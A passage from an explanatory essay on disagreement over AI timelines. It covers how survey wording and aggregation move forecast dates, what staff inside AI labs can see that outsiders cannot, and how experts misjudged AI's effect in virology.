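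Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they mention two other differences between the questions. Only people who read about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, so a few of those who read about occupations may have allowed for a war or a collapse. This second group had also just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs. The word "task" may also suggest something short and self-contained, while "occupation" may bring to mind responsibility, awkward clients and years of accumulated knowledge.

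If the last explanation is right, researchers had two different things in mind, and the dispute is partly about what words mean. But the survey gave them definitions about as explicit as survey definitions get. Question order is a less flattering explanation, since it implies that a few preliminary questions can move a forecast by decades.

The gap between the two wordings is also large compared with the change in forecasts after ChatGPT came out. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the forecast date for AI doing every task moved 13 years earlier. In 2023, asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the date by more than five times as much.

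### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of the milestone having happened to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability that it would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both forms give points on the same curve of probability over time, so someone with a fixed opinion should produce the same curve either way.

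Respondents who started from years gave later forecasts. Their answers imply a 50% chance of machines that can do every task within 34 years, compared with 17 years for those who started from probabilities. The same difference appeared in 2016 and 2022, and across the other milestones.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from the 2023 round, which show the effect without any statistical modelling. When people were asked for the year with a 50% chance of machines doing every task, the median answer was 20 years away. When they were asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only when they were asked about 40 years. Forecasts of when machines could replace retail salespeople differed in the same way. Among people asked for the chance by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among those asked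 for the year with a 50% chance, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

The form of the answer matters even more for very unlikely events. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which people who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. When people instead filled in "1 in X", next to examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The examples changed along with the format, so it is unclear which had the larger effect. Practised forecasters may also be less affected by such changes. Even so, the two medians differ by a factor of 750,000, while experts and superforecasters in the XPT differed by a factor of about eight on extinction from AI.

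Organisers can also avoid asking for a date. ESPAI's respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their research area had covered since they joined it. If an area had covered 40% of the distance in 12 years, it would need another 18 at the same pace. The median projection of this kind was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years researchers gave for every task and far from the 93 they gave for every occupation. This is some reason to think that the date for occupations is the outlier.

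In the XPT, the chance of transformative AI was much higher when a model calculated it from participants' forecasts than when participants estimated it directly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* uses a model by the research group Epoch AI that converts assumptions about AI development into a date for transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. With the participants' own forecasts as inputs, the model gives a 53% chance by 2070 for superforecasters and 65% for experts. Participants who answered directly said 3.75% and 16%, respectively. Switching methods changed each group's figure by about 49 points, far more than the roughly 12 points between the groups. Wording alone doesn't explain this gap, because the model adds assumptions that participants never endorsed. A forecaster may agree about how AI development will go but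 doubt that it will lead to anything transformative, so quoting the 53% as what superforecasters believe would badly misrepresent them.

### Turning thousands of answers into one date

The ESPAI organisers calculated the 2047 date from respondents' answers, and no respondent gave it directly. Each respondent gave three points. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's points and then combined the curves. Adamczewski redid the analysis using other methods to see which choices affect the result.

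The choice of curve matters little. Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves with two adjustable numbers, so each curve can pass through any two of a person's three points but usually misses the third. In one of the worst cases, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Adamczewski substituted curves that pass through all three points, and the combined result barely changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

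How the respondents' answers are combined matters more. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few respondents gave extremely large numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years, although the median was 70. Grace and colleagues instead averaged the respondents' probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median probability.

Suppose three experts put the chance of some milestone by 2045 at 1%, 5% and 90%, and the chance by 2100 at 10%, 95% and 99%. Between those dates, the mean rises from 32% to 68%, while the median rises from 5% to 95%. The 90% answer pulls the mean up for 2045 and the 10% answer pulls it down for 2100, so the mean gives a flatter curve that rises sooner but takes longer to approach certainty. Adamczewski's figures for ESPAI show the same pattern.

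| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The recalculated date for occupations, 2110, differs slightly from the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published. The year 2843 is in the table because some researchers gave occupations almost no chance of full automation even centuries from now, and the mean cannot reach 80% until their probability curves rise.

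Adamczewski's headline date of 2073 is 26 years later than the familiar 2047, but very little of that difference comes from the mathematics. For either question alone, the two methods give similar even-odds dates. The headline date moved because Adamczewski treated tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and gave them equal weight. The practical argument for combining them is that readers will remember one number whatever the researchers publish, and so far they have mostly chosen the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

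The sample is small, though the direction is clear enough. Still, 2073 is a compromise between two answers that cannot both be right, and no respondent gave it. Adamczewski acknowledges this, expresses very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject unstable. The recommended summary is a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, which at least avoids the false precision of a single year.

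### A share of votes reported as a probability

Researchers can also word a question one way and report the answers another way, as happened with LEAP's question about progress scenarios. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, but both figures were forecasts of how the panel would vote.

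A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the mismatch but could not at first persuade the institute that it mattered. The blogger titotal then took up the case, worked through the arithmetic and convinced the organisers. To see the problem, let $p$ be the chance of rapid progress, $a$ the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and $b$ the share that would choose it otherwise. The expected share of votes is

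$$s = pa + (1-p)b$$

Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance of happening, that nine in ten colleagues would recognise it if it did, and that one in ten would say it had happened even if it hadn't. The expected share of colleagues reporting rapid progress is then $s = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$. LEAP scored this question by squared error, so the panelist's best answer is this average, 26%. If LEAP had scored it by the absolute difference from the true share, the best answer would have been the most likely outcome, 10%. A reader of the announcement would have wanted the panelist's probability of rapid progress, 20%.

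The chance of rapid progress implied by the 23% figure depends on how the panelists who gave it expected the panel to vote. It is about 16% if they expected a split of nine to one in favour of the right answer, 5% if they expected eight to two, and 23% if they expected the panel to be unanimous. Nobody knows which applies, and some panelists probably ignored the question about votes and gave their own probability, as at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted doing. Karger and colleagues later asked a different sample directly how likely rapid progress was, and economists averaged 14%. That is compatible with the vote question having inflated LEAP's figure, but it doesn't prove it, because different people answered.

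The institute corrected the report and the announcement, which now give the 23% as a share of panelists. Its researchers had a sensible reason for asking the odd question, because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was "rapid", but anyone can count votes, which lets LEAP reward accuracy. They argued that the mistake did not greatly affect the report, because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. titotal agreed that a flaw in one of the 18 questions did not invalidate the rest, but that question was the closest to what most readers wanted to know.

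The argument over the correction also revealed a disagreement about how ambitious the slow scenario was. Bouchard thought the capabilities it describes, including household robots and the automation of day-long software jobs, had less than one chance in a thousand of arriving by the end of 2030. Other people had told the organisers that the scenario had already happened. Both sides had read the same description, with the same rules about cost and reliability.

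### What counts as being able to do something

Some of that confusion comes from the word "can". ESPAI counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. By this definition, AI "can" do things that no existing system does. But a hospital manager who asks whether AI can read scans wants to know whether a product on sale now can do it.

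Repeated attempts cause trouble even with an existing system. Suppose an AI solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, and its attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

Suppose an AI succeeds on 30% of its attempts, whether it is writing proofs or business plans. A mathematician with software that checks proofs can run ten attempts at each problem, discard the failures and report that the AI solves nearly all the problems. A manager who asks for one business plan, and has no quick way to tell a good plan from a bad one, gets a good plan only 30% of the time. Both could describe their experience accurately and still disagree about what AI can do.

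The software around a model also affects its results. It controls, for example, what the model sees, which tools it can use and how it keeps track of earlier steps. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup the same model scored 70.3%. The standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, because they are all tested under the same conditions. The higher score is more relevant to a company that can afford engineers to adapt the software to its own work. People can therefore truthfully quote the 100% to argue that AI has mastered this kind of reasoning, or the 70.3% to argue that it hasn't.

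The most consequential ambiguity is about which kind of work a claim about AI covers. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. One possible reason is that when a computer can check the answer, users can make repeated attempts and keep the one that passes, and developers can generate practice problems and reward correct solutions automatically. When success is a matter of judgement, as in setting a company's strategy, somebody has to assess each attempt.

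Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan use the distinction to argue for a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They think AI will be transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that superintelligence would follow. But they expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by capability, so they want institutional reform and more effort to make society resilient. A survey that sorts respondents by whether they think AI is advancing fast would group these three with people whose expectations they reject.

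Their position also shows how far differences in wording can explain the disagreement. Once people distinguish "capable of checkable work" from "capable of open-ended work", some apparent opponents will find that they agree about both. But definitions can't settle whether success at checkable work will carry over to open-ended work, because that is a factual question.

### How much disagreement precise questions leave

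People still disagree when they all answer the same precise question, which suggests that differing definitions don't cause most of the disagreement. The LEAP question about METR's time horizon specifies the kind of task, its length and the success rate, which leaves little room for different interpretations. The Forecasting Research Institute still found a gap of nine years between the median superforecaster and the median member of the public. Experts also disagree among themselves when they answer identical questions. Murphy and colleagues calculated that differences between individual experts account for about half the variance in LEAP's numerical forecasts.

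The researchers ESPAI surveyed are just as divided. In Adamczewski's combined figures, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Some of that spread comes from pooling answers to differently worded questions. But even among people who were all given the same definition, in the question about occupations, forecasts for the end of this century cluster near 0% and near 100%.

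Wording nevertheless moves dates further than group membership does.

| What differs | Milestone | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| Wording: occupations or tasks | Machines outperform people at everything (ESPAI, 2023) | 69 |
| Wording: year given or probability given | Machines outperform people at every task (ESPAI, 2023) | 17 |
| Group: public or superforecasters | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success (LEAP, 2026) | 9 |
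| Group: experts or superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 (LEAP, 2026) | 3 |

The comparison is rough because forecasts for distant events have more room to differ. Forecasts about eight-hour software tasks could not have differed by 69 years. The 17-year and 3-year figures are more comparable, because both concern broad milestones that respondents placed around the middle of the century.

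A large wording effect does not by itself explain a gap between groups. LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public all read the same text, and a wording that pushes everyone's date back by 17 years leaves the gaps between the groups unchanged. Wording can create a gap only if the groups interpret it differently, as the people who argued about the slow scenario did.

Differences in definition and wording affect comparisons between surveys much more. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters who resembled junior AI professionals. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years before ESPAI's date for a milestone of the same name. ESPAI's organisers produced a difference of the same size by changing the form of the answer. The two groups may really hold different views, and they answered at different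 times, but we can't tell from the dates alone how much they disagree.

Remarks by company leaders are even harder to compare with a survey, and differences in wording could explain more of the disagreement in some cases than in others. Altman predicted AGI within a presidential term, but there is no agreed test for AGI, and a lenient one might bring his forecast close to the experts'. Amodei was more specific. He expected AI that is broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. That description is close to ESPAI's machines that can do every task. "Almost" could exclude the hardest tasks, which might take many more years. But if the exceptions are few and minor, that one word can't easily explain the two decades between his date and the researchers' 2047.

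## What people inside AI companies can see

Amodei may also give an early date because he has seen evidence that most of the researchers haven't seen. His company trains new models, and its staff use them in their work before customers can.

### What counts as information asymmetry

Information asymmetry exists when one person has evidence that would change another person's forecast if they saw it. A secret that wouldn't change anyone's forecast, such as the name of a lab's next model, doesn't count.

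Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how large the effect can be. Let $H$ be the claim that AI will be able to do some job by 2030, and let $E$ be a test result from inside a lab. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is how many times more likely the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an engineer and an outsider both start at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and only the engineer sees a result that is four times as likely if the claim is true. The engineer moves to even odds, or 50%, while the outsider stays at 20%. Information asymmetry accounts for the whole 30-point gap, and showing the outsider the result would close it. An outsider who started at 5% would rise only to 17% after seeing the same result. The gap would shrink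 from 45 points to 33, and those 33 points would come from different starting assumptions.

Lab staff have four advantages of this kind. The most obvious is that they use unreleased models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, describes experiments its researchers ran in July and August with a model called Astra. By August 7, a month before publication, the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

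Labs also collect data on their own use of AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the data Anthropic has: internal tests of how well AI does research, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff use the models. Labs publish a little of this. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. In OpenAI's research organisation, the ratio was about three to one, and before June agents had worked fewer hours than people.

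Lab staff can also spend far more on running models. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest tenth used over $7,000 a day. That money pays for longer runs, repeated attempts and several agents working at once.

The last advantage is daily practice. People who use the newest tools every day learn which tasks to give them and how to check the results. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts.

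Outsiders could close part of this gap if they were willing to spend as much on AI as insiders do and gain practice using it. A bank could give its analysts $600 a day to spend on released models, starting tomorrow. Only the unreleased models and the AI companies' internal records would still be unavailable to them.

### A survey of Anthropic staff and the public

In August 2026 Sacher and colleagues put mostly the same questions to people inside and outside a frontier lab. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, describes the methods. At Anthropic, 1,334 staff across all departments answered an internal poll. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults through an online panel that people volunteer to join, and weighted the answers to match the population. Half of the adults answered questions about 2027 and half about 2030, while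 all the staff answered questions about 2030.

Respondents were asked when AI could do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company would use it that way. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but they differed greatly in what they expected by 2030 and in their experience of using AI at work.

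| Question | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
| AI can do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of own working time AI can cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% among workers |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

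The gap on Nobel-level discoveries may be slightly larger than it looks. Between 12% and 21% of adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left those answers out of the percentages. Counting them would put the share of all adults who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 between 31% and 34%. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question.

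The growth rates in the last row come from an economic model, not from direct forecasts by either group. Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers about AI into the model, which Anthropic had built for its scenarios of the US economy. Nolan (2026) describes two of these scenarios in Fortune. In one, AI matters about as much as the internet did, and in the other it can do half of all knowledge work by 2030. At 17.1% a year an economy doubles in a little over four years, and at 5.4% it takes about 13. When Karger and colleagues asked a different sample of Americans to forecast growth directly, the median for the years up to 2030 was only 2.4%, well below the rate the model produced from the public's answers about AI.

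Beliefs about time saved contribute most to the gap in implied growth, Park reports. Simple arithmetic, much cruder than Anthropic's model, shows why they matter so much. If AI helps with a share $s$ of someone's work and makes that part $k$ times as fast, total output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If AI doubles a person's speed on 28% of their work, their output rises by 16%. If it doubles their speed on 75% of their work, output rises by 60%, and if it quadruples their speed on that same share, output rises by 129%. A person who expects AI to help with most of their work therefore expects to gain much more from each improvement in speed.

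Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found the link very similar in strength. They conclude that the two groups have had different experiences of AI's abilities and do not seem to hold different theories of the job market. That contrasts with Karger and colleagues' finding that economists disagree mainly about what a given AI would do to the economy. The growth figures can't show which account is right, because Sacher and colleagues applied one economic model to everyone, so the figures could not reflect respondents' own theories of how AI affects growth.

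### Whether staff simply know more

Anthropic's staff and the public nearly agreed in the survey about what AI can do now. This complicates the obvious explanation that staff know more about AI and that the public would agree with them if it knew as much. If staff had a large advantage in knowing what AI can do, they should have rated present systems much higher than the public did. They may instead know more about how AI is progressing, because they have watched several generations of models arrive and have seen some of the next one. Staff could therefore agree with the public that AI cannot yet do a task, but have much better reasons for expecting it to do so soon.

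The answers about time saved are consistent with staff having better evidence, since people were describing their own work. But the answers could also reflect differences between jobs. A software company has many tasks that suit AI, and an engineer with expensive agents may finish them in a quarter of the time, while a nurse who uses a chatbot for paperwork may save less. Both can be right about their own jobs without either knowing more about what AI will be able to do in 2030. Users can also misjudge how much time AI saves them.

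Staff have two other reasons to expect fast progress. They chose to work at Anthropic, and many of them own shares in it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined the company in November 2025, had worked since 2019 on a research programme whose hypotheses he recalls as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, calls that focus prescient. He had taken these ideas seriously for almost seven years before he had an employee's access. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company of true believers, effective altruists and people with hopes for its stock-market flotation, which came three months after the survey. The staff may still be right, but they would probably have differed from the public even if Anthropic had shown them nothing.

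Heavy users outside the company offer a partial check on insiders' views, because most own no shares in it and none sees its internal data. In a survey of about 9,700 users of Claude, Anthropic's model, roughly half thought AI could already handle at least 30% of their tasks, according to the breakdown in The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. About 18% put the figure at 60% or more, and many more expected it to reach that level within a year. So people can expect rapid change without seeing a lab's internal data or owning its shares. But people who find AI disappointing tend to stop using it, so users are a self-selected group.

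Time should help to separate the explanations, because labs eventually release their unreleased models or better ones. DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026), a machine-written news brief, reports that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory thinks the company's use of AI is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy's. If this lead fully explains why staff and the public have different expectations, the public's expectations in early 2028 should be much like those of staff in August 2026. If the staff also differ by temperament, a gap should remain after outsiders have had the same tools for as long.

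Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, while implied growth had barely moved, from 5.4% to 5.6%. The direction is what one would expect if the public is catching up, but a five-point change over about a month, in a panel of volunteers, is too little evidence to support that conclusion.

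### What an outside evaluator saw at Anthropic

Better evidence that labs hold important private information comes from outsiders who have studied them from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks on the work, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

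They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They stressed how uncertain this was, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

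METR guessed that AI's help accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

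Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold anything that could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists the kinds of evidence that METR saw but could not describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how quickly training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disputes parts of the public version.

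The redactions show that an information gap exists, since experienced evaluators relied on evidence that nobody outside can read, but they don't show how large it is. Measuring it would require comparing METR's estimate from public evidence alone with the estimate its staff reached after seeing everything. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain, so an outsider can't assume that this evidence is overwhelming.

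METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used the company's models for free to analyse data. One team member discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Despite these weaknesses, an outsider has more reason to believe METR's estimate than the same number in a company's announcement.

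Outsiders can sometimes infer what is happening inside a lab from the figures it publishes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate from this how much faster the company's research has become. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the estimate depends heavily on them.

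Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of useful code also needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could at most double their output of useful code, because they would have only twice as much time for the other work. If they now produce eight times as much code, then coding used to take at least seven-eighths of their time, AI has sped up the other work too, or much of the extra code has little value, perhaps because they try many more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Someone inside the company could find out which explanation is true, but outsiders can't tell from the published number alone.

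### Insiders who disagree with each other

If private information explained most of the disagreement about AI, the people who have it should largely agree. They disagree on some questions but largely agree on others. For example, 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, but many did not. People who agree about AI could still answer differently because their jobs differ, and the published figures don't show how much of the split is due to those differences.

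Staff at one lab also see mainly that lab's progress, which may not be typical. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR included models from all developers in its analysis, it found progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. METR suggested the figure could be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If neither explains the difference, engineers at Anthropic have seen faster progress than engineers at other companies have.

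OpenAI's account of its own research suggests one reason colleagues at the same lab could disagree. Between January and July 2026, its agents generally became more successful at tasks of several lengths, but they do far more of some kinds of work than others. Staff say that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help researchers with their experiments. High-level planning still makes up a minimal share of what agents write. An employee who used to fix broken experiments has seen AI take over much of that work, while a colleague who decides which ideas to pursue has seen less change. If each generalises from their own work, they will disagree about how close AI is to doing research, even though both have inside knowledge.

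OpenAI also gives reasons to be cautious about its internal data. In the six months before the report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers were running more experiments, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI expects the work that AI does worst to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, so research may speed up less than code output. The company used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases where the outcome was unclear.

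Internal evidence can also be weak. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Labs' private information probably gives them a less clear view of the future than some outsiders imagine.

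### An experiment with access

Random assignment could help show how much of lab staff's views comes from what they learned at the lab and how much from who they were when they joined. Researchers would recruit people with no job or shares at a lab and ask them for forecasts. They would then randomly give half of them the newest tools and a lab-sized budget for several months, while the other half kept the tools they already used. At the end, everyone would answer the same questions again.

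Because chance decides who gets access, the two groups should start out with similar temperaments and interests. The effect of access is the change in the forecasts $F$ of the group that received it, minus the change in the other group's:

$$\text{effect} = (F_{\text{access, after}} - F_{\text{access, before}}) - (F_{\text{other, after}} - F_{\text{other, before}})$$

Subtracting the change in the group without access removes the influence of public news, which reaches both groups. Suppose 39% of each group at first expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If the share rises to 60% in the group with access and 44% in the group without, access accounts for 16 points, or about a third of the 52-point gap between Anthropic's staff and the public. The rest of the gap could come from who joins the company, from owning its shares, or from knowledge that people don't gain in a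 few months with the tools.

Reliably detecting an effect of that size would require around 150 people in each group. Giving 150 people $600 of AI a day for 60 working days would cost $5.4 million at list prices, which is expensive for a survey but small for a frontier lab. Unreleased models would be harder to include, because participants would have to keep them secret and labs worry about leaks. Researchers could test the effect of seeing unreleased work separately, by showing a third group internal results under a confidentiality agreement.

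The experiment would measure whether access changes people's minds, but not whether it makes them more accurate. Impressive tools may make people too confident. To compare the two groups' accuracy, the researchers would also need to ask questions that resolve within a year or two and score the answers.

Parts of this experiment already exist. METR has run trials in which software developers do some tasks with AI and some without it, but these measure AI's effect on their speed, not their beliefs about AI's future. By February 2026, METR was finding that developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and that the trial was probably missing the most active AI users. METR attributed this mainly to developers' growing expectations of AI, though it had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. An access experiment would face the same difficulty, because the people most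 eager for the newest tools would not want to risk being assigned to the group without them. Many in that group could also buy the released tools themselves.

METR's staff went through something close to the other half of the experiment when they spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. They were outsiders with no stake in the company, and they saw evidence that the public could not. But they did not publish forecasts from before they went in, there was no comparison group, and they had already chosen to make AI their career. They also did not all agree, even though they had the same evidence. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the finding of a doubled pace to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

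## When direct knowledge misleads

Even people with good access to the evidence can be wrong about AI. Biologists and programmers have misjudged AI in their own fields, sometimes by a wide margin.

Direct knowledge can be about a task, an AI system, or the system's effect on the task. A biologist knows the task, including which steps go wrong and how long people take to learn them. An engineer who tests AI models knows the system, including how often a particular model answers a particular kind of question correctly. Neither knows the system's effect, which is how much more people get done with it than without it, until somebody measures it.

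### Biologists and a troubleshooting test

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters badly misjudged when AI would match top virologists on a test. The experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. More than three-quarters had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research.

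Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, killing more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. One assumption was that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of working out why experiments had failed. The median expert first put the risk at 0.3% a year, then at 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

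The median respondent did not expect AI to match the top team of virologists on the test until after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the researchers measured how well teams of virologists do on the test because the forecasts suggested that this threshold mattered. Working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that tries to prevent pandemics, they found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team by April 2025. TIME reports that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and that respondents did not know SecureBio was testing AI systems for this ability.

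The institute says o3's achievement came in the months after the survey, so respondents had not overlooked a published result. They expected it to take at least five years, but it happened within about four months. To forecast well, they had to estimate both how well AI would do and how well the best team of virologists would do, so they could have given too late a date by underrating AI, overrating the virologists, or both.

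TIME's headline announced that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. That reading treats 1.5% as the experts' new estimate, but they gave it for a situation they thought unlikely. Suppose someone gave exactly the two median figures, and let $p$ be the chance they assigned to AI passing the threshold in time. Their overall risk of 0.3% must include the risk from the case in which AI passes, so

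$$1.5\% \times p \le 0.3\%, \quad \text{which means} \quad p \le 0.2$$

This person thought AI had at most a one-in-five chance of passing. They may have imagined that an AI able to pass so soon would be far ahead in other ways too. After learning that an ordinary commercial model had passed, they could reasonably raise their estimate to 1.5%, or decide that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had assumed. The institute told TIME it planned to ask the same experts again.

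Experts also thought precautions could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting around safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

### Too much faith in novices

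Later in 2025, forecasters made the opposite mistake about AI in the same field. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks. All could use the internet, and half could also use AI models available that summer, some with their biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 people predicted before they saw the results. The table gives their median forecasts of the percentage of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

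| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30 | 40 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8 | 16 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12 | 27 |
| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people succeeding without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from AI, but four successes among about 77 people would be very unlikely if the true success rate were 27%, let alone 40%.

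Virologists knew the tasks best and gave the least accurate forecasts, though there were only 17 of them, so the difference from other groups could be due to chance. Most of their error came from overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They expected 30% of novices to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual rate, and expected AI to add about ten points. People who have done laboratory work for years may forget how hard it is to learn. Superforecasters estimated the novices' success rate without AI well, but still expected AI to double it.

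Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They still expected AI to become more useful to novices, but slowly. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

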